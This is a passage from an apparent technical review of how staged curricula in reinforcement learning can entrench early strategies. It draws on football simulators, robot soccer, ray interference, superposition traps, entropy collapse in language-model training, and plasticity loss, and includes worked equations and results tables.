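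### Whether the practice games favour a rush

The rules of the practice games may also encourage simple strategies. In the Electronic Arts curriculum, a game lasts at most 500 steps, a sixth of a full match. It ends at the first goal, at a foul, or when a player goes out of bounds. There is no offside rule. Full matches with offside begin only in the self-play phases.

The missing offside rule probably doesn't favour carrying the ball, because offside restricts passes to teammates waiting behind the defence, and a player running with the ball can't be offside. Removing the rule allows a different shortcut, in which a forward waits beside the goal for long passes.

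The time limit and the first-goal rule are more likely to favour a rush. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rushing team scores in 26% of 100-step periods and concedes in 18%, while a patient team scores in 10% and concedes in 1%. At most one goal falls in each period. If a team scores with probability a and concedes with probability b, its chance of scoring first within five periods is

a / (a + b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)⁵).

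This comes to 56% for the rushing team and 40% for the patient one. If a goalless game doesn't count as a win, the rushing team passes a 55% threshold and the patient team does not. But over a full match of 30 periods, the patient team would win about 90% of the time and the rushing team about 70%. Short games reward a team for scoring soon, even if it often concedes, while a full match gives a weaker defence more time to concede goals.

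The smaller rewards have the opposite effect. Baghi and colleagues describe a passing reward of 0.05 for any successful pass, whereas Lin and colleagues mention only passes before a goal. If every successful pass earns the reward, 20 passes are worth as much as a goal, and a team could learn to pass a great deal without getting any closer to scoring.

### A bonus for unfamiliar situations

Baghi and colleagues thought that better exploration would make training faster. Their main method was random network distillation, which gives an agent extra reward for reaching situations it has rarely seen. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced the method for single agents.

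The method needs two additional networks. One has random weights that never change. It takes in a description of the whole pitch and puts out four numbers, which mean nothing in themselves. The other network trains on the situations the team reaches and tries to predict those four numbers. It becomes accurate on situations that come up often and stays inaccurate on rare ones, so its error is a rough measure of novelty. If s is the situation after the players have acted, f(s) the fixed network's output and g(s) the prediction, the team's total reward is

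R + 0.0001 × (g(s) − f(s))²,

where R is TiZero's ordinary reward and the squared term is an average over the four outputs.

A team that keeps making the same run soon gets almost no bonus for it, but it still gets one for a new arrangement of players. The bonus doesn't depend on whether the new arrangement is any good, so it might lead the team to discover passing moves or to wander into corners of the pitch where nothing useful happens.

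Baghi and colleagues also added the bonus late, after 700 rollouts, to give the networks time to warm up. Each rollout collects 500 steps from each of 40 copies of the game, or 20,000 steps in all. Their teams took about 260 rollouts per scenario on average, and the easiest scenarios presumably took fewer, so a typical team had probably passed at least two scenarios before the bonus began. The bonus therefore came too late to prevent a habit from forming in those scenarios, though it could still help a team drop one.

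### The results, and how they changed

Baghi and colleagues trained each type of team five times from different random starting points, or seeds. Each run lasted 170 million steps and took about a week. The table shows the results for the plain team and the team with the bonus. The figures for the team with the bonus are the same in both versions of the paper, but those for the plain team changed considerably.

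| | Plain team, 2025 version | Plain team, 2026 version | With bonus, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum scenarios passed, out of 10 | 7.6 | 10 | 10 |
| Rollouts per scenario | 176 | 275 | 262 |
| Challenge phases passed | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rollouts per Challenge phase | 1,439 | 2,940 | 2,297 |
| Generalise phases passed | 0 | none | 0.25 |

In the 2025 version, the results fitted the suspicion of overfitting well. Plain teams passed 7.6 scenarios on average, close to the difficult jump between the seventh and the eighth, while teams with the bonus passed all ten. Better exploration seemed to get them past the point where the others got stuck. In the revised version, the plain teams also pass all ten, so there is no longer a failure to attribute to overfitting.

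The headline gain fell from 18.8% to 13.3%, but the two figures appear to measure different things. The first can be reproduced by averaging three increases in the number of phases passed: 31.6% for the curriculum, 0% for Challenge and 25% for Generalise. The 25% is doubtful because the team without the bonus passed no Generalise phases, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The second figure appears to measure speed. The team with the bonus used 4.9% fewer rollouts per scenario and 21.9% fewer per Challenge phase. These reductions average 13.4%, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

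The team with the bonus saved 13 rollouts per scenario in the curriculum. That is too few to mean much, since the reported spread among runs is 20 for the plain team and 51 for the bonus team. The saving in the Challenge phase is larger, but the bonus team passed only half as many of those phases on average. If the speed figure covers only phases that a team passed, it leaves out the runs that got stuck. The bonus team's one advantage in the later phases is that it passed 0.25 Generalise phases on average, which must come from very few runs.

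The averages also hide some of the variation because they are interquartile means, which give the best and worst runs little or no weight. With only five runs, this removes much of the evidence about how often training goes wrong.

In the 2025 version, Baghi and colleagues also plotted the win rate of the best run of each type. Near the end of training, the plain team's win rate fell steeply and its reward turned negative, while the team with the bonus kept improving until it passed a phase. They take this as a sign that exploration keeps a team from getting stuck. But the comparison covers only two runs, and a team's win rate normally drops whenever it moves up, because its new opponents are stronger.

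### How the teams played

The researchers then had the best model from each run play 50 full matches against the simulator's built-in team at medium strength. In the revised version, the plain team took 0.66 shots per match and scored with 5.5% of them. The team with the bonus took only 0.11 shots per match and scored with about 23% of them, or 18% in the 2025 figures. This is roughly one scoring shot every 28 matches for the plain team and one every 40 for the team with the bonus, whose higher accuracy is based on only a handful of goals.

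The plain team made 31 pass attempts per match, and the team with the bonus made 28. After much longer training, TiZero made 19.2 and scored 3.42 goals per match, although against different opponents. So teams can pass frequently long before they can score, particularly if they are rewarded for every pass. After a week of training, these teams weren't good enough to show which early habits matter in strong play.

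A third type of team comes closest to the pattern that Baghi and colleagues suspected. It used another kind of bonus, from a network that learns which individual actions tend to lead to TiZero's ordinary reward. These teams got through the early scenarios quickly, at about 91 rollouts each, but typically stopped advancing after eight. The best passed nine scenarios, and none reached the self-play phases. In matches against the built-in team, they attempted only 5.5 passes but kept the ball for about 1,009 steps, compared with 646 for the plain team. None of their shots scored. Baghi and colleagues again suggest that the team "potentially overfits" to carrying the ball into the goal.

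An early shortcut would produce fast early progress followed by failure, but the learned bonus might have caused the failure by itself. It changed what the team was rewarded for in every scenario, and may have taught the players to hold on to the ball. The timing supports this explanation. Eight scenarios at 91 rollouts each add up to about 730 rollouts, and according to the 2025 version, the bonus started after 700. If so, the team did nearly all of its fast learning without the bonus and got stuck soon after receiving it. This calculation is rough because it multiplies averages from different runs.

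The match statistics also can't show whether these teams carried the ball into the goal. They count shots that score, and carrying the ball over the line may not register as a shot. Counting goals by type in each scenario would have tested the suspicion directly.

### Smaller teams and other curricula

Other football studies support staged training more clearly than they support the worry that it teaches shortcuts. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* reports results for several hand-made curricula for full matches against the simulator's hard team. The best curriculum of 11-against-11 games gave an average return of −2.08, and the best curriculum of practice scenarios gave −0.85. A curriculum whose difficulty increased smoothly did best, with a return of 1. This fits the concern at Electronic Arts about uneven jumps in difficulty, but a large jump can hurt a team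 whether or not it has learned a shortcut.

Samtani, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar (2021), in *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch*, used a different simulator and trained players in three stages. One player first learned to score on an empty pitch, then another learned to beat that player one against one, and finally a team of two learned to beat two of the one-against-one players. The final opponents could not coordinate because neither had learned to take account of a teammate. The three stages together took just under 40 million steps of experience, whereas earlier work on the same game had needed at least 40 billion.

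The team of two started by chasing the ball. The players' average speed towards the ball rose early in the last stage, dropped sharply, and then rose again more slowly. This simple early strategy didn't prevent passing, and later in training the players passed more than their opponents did.

The chasing was probably not a habit left over from the previous stage, however. Samtani and colleagues started each stage with new networks because the number of players the agent observed had changed. The learning algorithm kept a replay buffer, and the researchers added the fixed opponents' moves to the training data so that the new players could learn from the old ones. In the one-against-one stage, this raised the success rate by 20%. The new players couldn't inherit a habit through their networks' weights, but they could still learn it from the old players' experience. The reward for approaching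 the ball is another possible cause of the chasing, since it was present from the start.

In *Learning Complex Teamwork Tasks Using a Given Sub-task Decomposition* (Fosong, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), two attackers practised attacking drills and two defenders practised defending drills before all four trained together in a two-dimensional football game. The researchers trained four pairs of each kind and tried all 16 combinations. The combined teams learned the game much faster than teams that started from scratch, even when the steps spent on drills were counted.

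In this game, though, a solo run is a good strategy. Fosong and colleagues noticed that a team could do very well if one player learned to dodge the opponents and score while the others defended on the rare occasions they needed to. If a player learns to run past everyone in an attacking drill, the run still works in the target stage, so it isn't an early shortcut. The same run might fail against stronger defenders, so results from one football simulator may not apply to another.

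They also built a much simpler game, Chainball, in which four players move the ball along a line of 11 positions towards one goal or the other. At each position, the players' joint choice of actions determines the chance that the ball moves forward. Teams that had practised in pairs did better than teams that started from scratch, but didn't reach the best possible score. At the position nearest the opponent's goal, 54% of the 48 trained teams preferred a joint action that wasn't the best. In 58% of those cases, no player could have improved the result by changing only their own action.

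This is the coordination trap from the previous section, in a staged game. Fosong and colleagues attribute it to players exploring at the same time, which makes good joint actions look unreliable. They tried a method that makes players explore less in situations they know from their drills and keeps them closer to what they learned there. The method improved results in Chainball, whereas it should have worsened them if the drills had mainly taught bad habits. In the two-dimensional football game, it did not improve on ordinary staged training.

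### Football with robots

Recent work on robots shows the benefits of staged training more often than its costs. *Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026) compares two robots trained for the same total number of iterations. One learned human-like kicking motions before practising shooting, while the other learned everything in a single stage. The staged robot shot more accurately. In *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025), a robot's kicking accuracy rose from 20% to 90% after it moved from simple kicks to kicks aimed at a chosen spot, while its kick speed fell from 1.5 to 1.3 metres per second. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the curriculum from that of more training.

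The closest example of a persistent early habit is a preference for one foot. *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* discusses an earlier system, RoboNaldo, which began by imitating a single recorded human kick. The next stage of training added rewards for hitting a target, and the last taught the robot to approach the ball. After all three stages, the robot still favoured its right foot and had trouble with targets that were high or far to the side.

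The first stage may have caused this, but RoboNaldo also kept earning a reward for imitating the recorded kick in the later stages. Such a reward encourages a robot to keep making the old movement, even if the movement would be easy to unlearn. *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* measures a related effect in a robot that switches between walking and kicking. When the researchers kept the rewards for imitating a kick at a tenth of their normal weight during walking, the robot's average error in following commands to walk backwards rose by 0.12. At half weight it rose by 0.33, and the robot did worse at all eight points in training where they compared it with a version that switched those rewards off.

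## How early success leaves other strategies untried

Unlike a robot that still earns a reward for copying an old kick, an agent that has just left stage one of the two-action example gains nothing from its habit of rushing, because passing now scores more often. It may keep rushing anyway, because its own policy determines which experience it learns from. If it rushes on 97 attacks in 100, it collects almost no evidence about passing. Training then does little to make passing more likely, so the agent rushes about as often in the next batch of attacks.

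The same loop creates the habit in stage one. Scoring by rushing makes rushing more likely, so the next batch contains more rushes and fewer passes. On-policy algorithms are the most vulnerable to this because they don't keep earlier passes in a replay buffer.

### How long a rusher takes to recover

Suppose the policy has one adjustable number θ, known as a logit, and the agent passes with probability

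p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

At θ = 0 the agent passes half the time. In stage one it scores on a fraction 0.9 − 0.4p of its attacks, where p is the probability that it passes, so the promotion threshold determines how often it still passes when it advances to the next stage.

In the target stage the average score is 0.05 + 0.35p. Gradient ascent moves θ in proportion to how much a small change in θ would raise that score, which is 0.35p(1 − p). The resulting change in p is p(1 − p) times the change in θ, so

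dp/dt = 0.35 p²(1 − p)².

The factor p(1 − p) appears once because an agent that rarely passes rarely sees a pass succeed, and again because a probability near zero hardly moves when its logit changes. Integrating gives the time the agent needs to get back to passing half the time:

(1/0.35) × [1/p − 1/(1 − p) − 2 ln(p/(1 − p))].

In stage one, rushing has an advantage of 0.40, so p falls at the rate 0.40p²(1 − p)². In the table, the agent starts stage one passing half the time. The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the ratios matter.

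| Promotion threshold | Chance of passing at promotion | Time in stage one | Time to recover in target stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 12 | 14 |
| 85% | 12.5% | 27 | 31 |
| 89% | 2.5% | 116 | 132 |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 85% adds about 17 units to the recovery, while the smaller increase from 85% to 89% adds about 102. The agent also spends about three quarters of its time in stage one on those last four points.

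In this model, crowding out is a delay and is never permanent, because p rises in the target stage whenever it is above zero. Recovery takes only about 1.14 times as long as the agent spent in stage one, whatever the threshold, so a long delay requires long early practice.

Real training is less orderly because an agent learns from samples, whereas the equation uses exact averages. At p = 0.025, a batch of 100 attacks contains on average one goal from a pass, and 37% of batches contain none. Recovery time also depends on the update rule. A natural policy gradient, which corrects for how slowly probabilities near zero change, gives dp/dt = 0.35p(1 − p). Under this rule, the agent promoted at 89% takes 3.3 times as long to recover as the one promoted at 80%, instead of 9.5 times. The model also leaves out an exploration bonus, which would stop p from falling so low.

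The example leaves out two other things that could make a real agent's position worse. A real network uses the same weights in many situations, so learning in one can undo learning in another. The example also assumes that passing scores 40% of the time however little the agent has practised it, but a real agent would probably score less often at first.

### When two situations share a network

In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) studied shared weights in about the smallest possible case. An agent sees one of two contexts and picks one of two actions. It earns 1 if the action suits the context and 0 otherwise. In football, the contexts could be a weak defence, where the agent should rush, and a strong one, where it should pass. The agent has a separate weight for each context and a shared weight that favours one action in both contexts, so changing the shared weight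 helps in one context and hurts in the other.

Let J₁ and J₂ be the chances that the agent acts correctly in each context. Schaul and colleagues measure interference as the cosine of the angle between the gradients of J₁ and J₂. The cosine is positive when improving J₁ also improves J₂, and negative when it makes J₂ worse. Here the gradients point along (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1). These vectors have a dot product of −1 and each has length √2, so the cosine is −1/2 throughout training.

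If the agent trains on both contexts at once and learns from its own actions, the scores change at the rates

dJ₁/dt = 2a₁² − a₁a₂ and dJ₂/dt = 2a₂² − a₁a₂,

where a₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) and a₂ = J₂(1 − J₂). Whenever a₁ is more than twice a₂, J₂ falls. An agent that is right 30% of the time in the first context and 10% in the second has a₁ = 0.21 and a₂ = 0.09, so it gets better at the first and worse at the second, although it is training on both. Schaul and colleagues call this a winner-take-all region. If both scores start near zero, the agent is more likely than not to start in one.

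Training then moves the agent towards the corner where J₁ = 1 and J₂ = 0, which is a saddle point. Learning stops exactly there, but an agent with even a little success in the second context eventually moves away. Near the corner, the total score plateaus. It rises at a rate of 0.016 when J₁ = 0.9 and J₂ = 0.1, and about 80 times more slowly when J₁ = 0.99 and J₂ = 0.01.

Under the same equations, training the agent on the first context alone, as a curriculum would, lowers the second logit by half as much as it raises the first. An agent that starts at 50% in both and trains until it reaches 90% in the first falls to 25% in the second. At 99% it falls to 9%, and at 99.9% to 3%. The last few points gained in the first context therefore cause a larger loss in the second, even when the agent can tell the two defences apart.

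Ray interference disappears if each context has its own weights, because progress in one can no longer push the other's score towards zero. It also disappears if the agent collects its data by acting uniformly at random. The weights still conflict, but the agent now tries the right action in the second context half the time, however rarely its policy would choose it, so learning there no longer slows to zero as the score falls. Even taking random actions 10% of the time keeps some learning going at J₂ = 0.

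The theory predicts that the agent will eventually succeed in both contexts, since that is the only stable end point, but the delay can be very long. In simulations with eight contexts and eight actions, the agent typically learned the later contexts one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

Schaul and colleagues suspect that the same process explains some plateaus in Atari games, but they point out that many agents learn complex tasks without any visible plateau. They also argue, without testing it, that a curriculum that picks tasks by recent progress strengthens the winner-take-all effect, because it gives the agent more of whatever the agent is already learning.

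### When neglect makes the better move worse

An agent that hasn't practised passing will usually pass badly. If its passes score less often than a rush, training will steer it away from passing, even though a practised pass would be better. The agent is right that rushing works better with its present skills, but acting on that estimate keeps it from practising and improving its passing.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out an exact case. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting some of them overlap. Their smallest example has three features, two dimensions and two routes. On route S, features 1 and 2 never occur together, so a network trained on S can store both in the same direction without confusing them. On route E, the agent sometimes needs both at once, and the network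 then mixes them up. With this network, the agent earns 0 on S and −0.5 on E, but it would earn 0.5 on E with a network of the same size trained there.

Occasional visits to E don't move the agent off S, because the network that best fits its data keeps the two features merged until it takes E in about 38% of episodes. With the payoffs above, an agent that starts out taking E in less than roughly 44% of episodes ends up on S permanently, and one that starts higher ends up on E. This is a stronger claim than the one made for ray interference, because more training of the same kind doesn't get the agent off S. The calculation assumes that the network refits perfectly after every change of policy, although Shi and colleagues also prove that the trap holds nearby agents when the network and policy learn at the same time.

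They then trained neural networks with PPO on a noisier version of the task. Of 100 agents that began by taking E about 10% of the time, 96 finished preferring S. All 100 that began at 86% finished preferring E, and they earned more. These agents had to pass everything they observed through two dimensions. With 64 dimensions, all 200 agents finished preferring E, so a large network may avoid this particular trap.

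### What practice in later stages changes

The same paper also includes a four-stage task that is closer to a curriculum. At each stage, the agent can exit for a bonus or try to advance. The exit bonus is 1 at the first stage and 2.5 at the last, and advancing past the last stage gives 3. Whichever it chooses, the agent must then reproduce some hidden values from noisy readings. The larger its error, the more likely it is to fail and have to repeat the stage. The agent has 32 steps in total.

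When agents always started at the first stage, those with a two-dimensional (narrow) bottleneck earned about 0.61 on average, and those with a 64-dimensional (wide) one earned 1.67. Exiting at once was worth more to the agent than advancing in all 60 narrow runs, and less in all 60 wide runs. The narrow agents reached the same result whether they had begun by advancing 10%, 50% or 90% of the time.

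Shi and colleagues next varied the practice agents got in later stages. They prepared 20 narrow and 20 wide agents, with half the simulators starting at the first stage and half at the last. They then made copies of each agent. One copy always started at the first stage, while another started at each of the four stages equally often. After 4.2 million steps, both trained for another 4.2 million from the first stage only. Some narrow copies also had a frozen encoder, the part of the network that turns readings into features. The table gives the average return from the first stage at the end of training.

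| Network | First-stage starts throughout | All four stages, then first only |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, encoder learning | 0.47 | 1.23 |
| Narrow, encoder frozen | −0.33 | 1.07 |
| Wide, encoder learning | 1.67 | 1.68 |

Starting at later stages helped every narrow agent, and the benefit lasted after those starts ended. Much of the benefit came from preventing a loss of skill. When the copies separated, the narrow agents with learning encoders had an average error of 0.32 when advancing from the first stage. Training from the first stage alone raised this error to 0.61, while practice at all four stages lowered it to 0.22. The agents trained only from the first stage lost a skill they needed for the larger reward because they got too little practice at it. This is closer to forgetting than to failing to learn something new, but it comes from the same loop between policy and data.

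Merged features can't be the full explanation, because agents with frozen encoders couldn't change their features and still did far better when they practised the later stages.

Shi and colleagues also tried to rescue a narrow agent late, after 8.4 million steps of ordinary training. Extra practice at advancing left its return at 0.61 to 0.64. The test used only one agent and a different kind of practice from the four-stage starts, so it is only weak evidence that timing matters.

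### Half the episodes, a third of the practice

DoorKey is a public test environment in which an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Shi and colleagues took six partly trained agents, three at each of two network widths, and trained copies of each for another 262,144 steps with either a learning or a frozen encoder. Some copies started every episode at the beginning of the task. Others trained with stage mixing, in which about half the episodes began just after the agent had picked up the key, unlocked the door or walked through it. A third group trained with door drills, in which about half the episodes began at an unlocked door, either open or closed.

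| Training | Added starts, share of episodes | Added starts, share of steps | Share of steps after unlocking | Successes in 2,400 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary starts | none | none | 4–8% | 543 |
| Stage mixing | 47–50% | 23–35% | 17–20% | 705 |
| Door drills | 48–50% | 23–36% | 30–37% | 547 |

Episodes that start later tend to end sooner, so the half that started later supplied only a quarter to a third of the practice. A developer who mixes stages by counting episodes could easily overestimate how much training the harder stages get.

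Stage mixing raised the success rate in 11 of 12 comparisons with ordinary starts. Door drills gave agents the most practice after unlocking and improved their choices at the door in all 12 comparisons, but the success rate rose in only seven. In 94% of the failures after door drills, the agent never opened the door and so never reached the situation it had drilled, which is why practice in later stages has to include the steps that lead to them.

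Shi and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits of the DoorKey evidence. A planner with full knowledge of the grid found the later states, and a real developer may not have such a planner. The agents never went back to ordinary starts, so nobody knows whether the gains would last. The results also don't show that superposition caused the original difficulty, since network size, exploration and optimization could all have contributed. The evidence on early shortcuts is also incomplete, because the stages are points along one task, not easier versions of it, and no experiment varied how long agents practised an easy version.

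The theory suggests that keeping a minimum share of the training weight on rarely chosen actions would help, without requiring special starting states. Shi and colleagues tried something similar in Crafter, a survival game where agents make better and better tools. When training the agent's model of the game, they divided a quarter of the weight equally among the tool levels the agent had reached. The average score rose from 7.83 to 8.43, with gains in all three pairs of runs.

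### Falling entropy in language models

Language models explore by sampling from their own probabilities, so researchers can watch exploration shrink during training. They measure it by entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its choices evenly and low when it nearly always does the same thing. For the rusher it is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This is 0.69 when the agent passes half the time, 0.56 at the 80% threshold and 0.12 at the 89% threshold.

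*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reported that entropy fell sharply early in training across many runs with no intervention to preserve it. Performance R followed the formula R = −a·e^H + b, where H is entropy and a and b are constants fitted to the runs, so performance can't rise above b − a once entropy is gone. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a model's outputs became more alike as its reward rose. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a single search agent's entropy dropped from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps as it stopped exploring.

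Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this happens. The policy narrows when training favours an action that is already common, and widens when training favours a rare one. A good starting model already favours many of the right actions, so training usually narrows the policy. An agent that has found the best action should mostly take it, so narrowing is not a fault in itself, but it becomes one when the task changes.

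Petrenko and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on either competition mathematics or AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent operates apps, and then switched it to the other. GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem, reduced the model's entropy by nearly 90% over training. Models trained with GRPO did markedly worse on the second task than models trained with methods that preserve entropy. This held in both directions, with results averaged over three runs each.

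This is the closest to a direct test of the loop across stages in language models, and its result matches the theory's prediction. But Petrenko and colleagues varied the algorithm rather than the length of the first stage, so some of the difference may come from the algorithms themselves. Mathematics is also not an easier version of operating apps.

Petrenko and colleagues also found that rounding errors can cause entropy to fall. Many training programs round probabilities to 16 bits, and the resulting errors limit increases in the probabilities of rare actions. After the researchers corrected the rounding and switched to a more precise number format, entropy rose in one algorithm where it had previously collapsed. Some reported collapses may therefore be due to a software problem.

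The narrowing may also be partly specific to the training tasks. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models' uncertainty about the text of the problems themselves fell faster for the kind of problem they trained on than for other kinds. If the same is true of their answers, a new stage that looks very similar to the old one, as in a football curriculum, would leave less room for exploration than one that looks different.

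Low entropy does the most harm when the model rarely produced the right answer before training. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that training on a model's own samples reinforced its most confident answers to such problems, even when those answers were wrong. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models that never produced a target quotation before training did not learn it, because they never earned a reward for it.

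### How rare is too rare

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured that limit. They trained small language models on nine million text games in which a key usually opens a chest. In a few games the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. The key also fails one time in five by chance, so the best plan for a reliable chest is to try the key twice and then switch tools. By choosing which games the models learned from, the researchers controlled how often a model would switch before reinforcement learning began.

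When models already switched fairly often, reinforcement learning moved them towards the better choice, whether that meant switching more or less, despite their success with the key. But when the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the games, models learned it in none of 90 runs, and training reduced the small probability they had given it by between a quarter and a half. The two-action equation does not fit these runs, because in it the better action always becomes more likely. Here the key kept earning rewards in most games, and the switch succeeded too rarely to outweigh those rewards.

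Each model faced nine such chest-like puzzles, and most runs learned to switch in either all of them or none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch in none, 53 in all nine and only 19 in some. The models were trained with GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues therefore calculated, before training, how many groups could be expected to include at least one attempt that switched and won. This number predicted which runs would succeed. With about 10 such groups over a whole run, one run in ten learned to switch, rising to half with 35 groups and nine in ten with 80.

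A strategy that is too rare to be learned with one training budget can be learned with a larger one. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before. The failed runs had also done little lasting harm. When the researchers continued training from 30 of them, 21 learned to switch, compared with 9 of 10 runs that began from the original model. That difference is small enough to be chance. Splitting one budget into eight fresh starts, instead of continuing a single run, reduced successes from 9 in 10 to 3 in 10.

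That counts against the idea that practising the wrong strategy prevents an agent from learning the right one later, at least in models this small (the largest had 85 million parameters). But these models learned their preference for the key by imitating recorded games. An agent that learns to rush by reinforcement learning may start the next stage with far less entropy, and the long training may have changed its network in other ways.

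## How early training can weaken later learning

An agent that never passes can't learn that passing works. But even an agent that passes fairly often in the target stage, and whose passes sometimes lead to goals, may fail to improve, because the long early stage may have left it with a network that learns poorly from new data. More exploration would then help little, since the agent already has the experience it needs.

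### Too much training on the first data

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with a simulated four-legged robot that learns to run. They used SAC, which has a replay buffer and normally makes one update per simulator step. In their first experiment, the agent collected only 100 data points, trained on them for 100,000 updates, and then trained normally. After almost a million new steps, it hadn't recovered. A penalty on large weights, a standard treatment for overfitting, made almost no difference at any of the 11 strengths they tried. They named the problem the primacy bias, after the human tendency to give first impressions too much weight.

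This result doesn't explain why the agent failed. If the agent never saw a good run, the cause could be the feedback loop between its policy and the data it collects.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained a different SAC agent with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights and the same settings. The new agent improved quickly and came close to the best possible performance. If the buffer had lacked the necessary experience, the new agent should have struggled too. The failing agent therefore had useful data but could not learn from it.

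The separation isn't perfect, because the new agent also collected its own data, and some of its success may have come from better exploration. But another case from the same work supports the same conclusion. An agent learning to swing up a pole made no progress, even though it had reached the goal in about 2% of the attempts in its buffer.

### Resets

To fix this, the researchers replaced some or all of the network's weights with new random ones at regular intervals and kept the replay buffer. They reset SAC's networks completely every 200,000 steps. For SPR, which learns Atari games, they reset only the last of five layers, and for DrQ, which controls simulated robots from images, they reset the last three of seven. The table gives interquartile means for each method at its best settings.

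| Algorithm | Tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games (human level = 1) | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | 10 movement tasks, from body readings | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | 19 movement tasks, from images | 569 | 762 |

An agent's performance drops sharply after a reset, but the agent soon recovers by training on the experience stored in its replay buffer. When the researchers also emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch.

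How much resets helped depended on how heavily the agent reused its data. These are the SAC scores at different numbers of updates per step:

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At SAC's normal rate of one update per step, resets seem to have hurt more than they helped, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. In these experiments, the primacy bias arises mostly when the agent reuses data heavily.

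That limits how far they apply to curricula. TiZero and the teams at Electronic Arts learned with versions of PPO, which don't keep a replay buffer. By the later stages, PPO has no first-stage data left to overfit to, and it would have no stored data to help it recover from a reset. Resetting all of a football team's weights at the start of full matches would leave it facing the same sparse reward that the curriculum was supposed to get around.

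### What changes inside the network

Plasticity loss, a network's declining ability to learn from new data as training goes on, is a broader idea that doesn't depend on a replay buffer. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, define it by comparison with a fresh network. Suppose the old network and one with random weights both train on the same new task for the same number of updates. The plasticity loss is

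(final error of the old network) − (final error of the fresh network).

A positive number means that the earlier training has done harm.

Researchers also look for signs of the problem inside the network, such as a growing number of inactive units. In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative for all the data, the unit contributes nothing and receives no gradient, so it tends to stay inactive.

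Another sign is that the weights keep growing. An update of the same size then changes the network proportionally less, and large weights can make training unstable.

Researchers also measure feature rank, roughly the number of independent features the network uses to represent a situation. When feature rank falls, the network represents different situations in similar ways. A football agent might then represent a weak defence and a strong one almost identically, which would make it hard to learn different responses to them.

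According to Klein and colleagues, researchers have shifted their focus from early overfitting to these measurable changes. They think that heavy data reuse amplifies plasticity loss but is unlikely to be its main cause, because the loss also appears in Atari agents that reuse their data at an ordinary rate. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown, and any of these changes could be a symptom rather than the cause. Sharp curvature in the error surface, which many researchers suspected was the cause, may be one such symptom. Klein and colleagues describe an experiment in which resets improved scores more than a method that reduced the curvature, even though the resets left it much higher.

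In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) explain the primacy bias differently. SAC trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward will follow an action. The critic learns partly from its own predictions, including predictions for actions the agent has hardly tried. If some of these are too high, training can push them higher until they bear no relation to the real rewards. The researchers prevented this by scaling the critic's internal features to a fixed length, and their agents could then learn with many updates per step and no resets.

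Klein and colleagues report that with this change, even agents that had trained heavily on a few early samples could match agents that hadn't. This is strong evidence against simple overfitting, because the same early training was harmless when the predictions stayed under control. PPO's critic is probably less exposed to this problem, since it learns mostly from the results of the policy's recent actions.

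In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) tried to tell the two problems apart. They measured plasticity by randomly shifting the outputs a network should produce and checking how much of the resulting error it could remove in a fixed number of updates. They trained SAC agents on three movement tasks with varying amounts of sensor noise.

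In the two hardest settings, the largest drop in plasticity came very early in training. On the four-legged running task with heavy noise, the critic's predictions also grew out of control, and training never recovered. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that plasticity loss alone tends to cause a gradual decline, while runaway predictions cause a collapse. On the easiest task, agents with more plasticity performed slightly worse by the end of training, so losing plasticity doesn't always hurt performance.

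*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links plasticity loss to a falling effective learning rate, which is roughly how far each update moves the weights relative to their size. Raising the effective rate restored much of the network's ability to learn new features. If that holds for agents in a curriculum, a developer could try raising the learning rate at each promotion.

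### Plasticity loss without a replay buffer

On-policy learning doesn't prevent the problem. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO agents to collect blue jewels and avoid red ones in small mazes. Training ran for ten rounds, starting with 100 mazes. Between rounds, they either scrambled the layout of the agent's observations, replaced the mazes with 100 new ones, or added 100 new mazes to the old set. They compared agents that kept their weights between rounds with agents that started each round from random weights.

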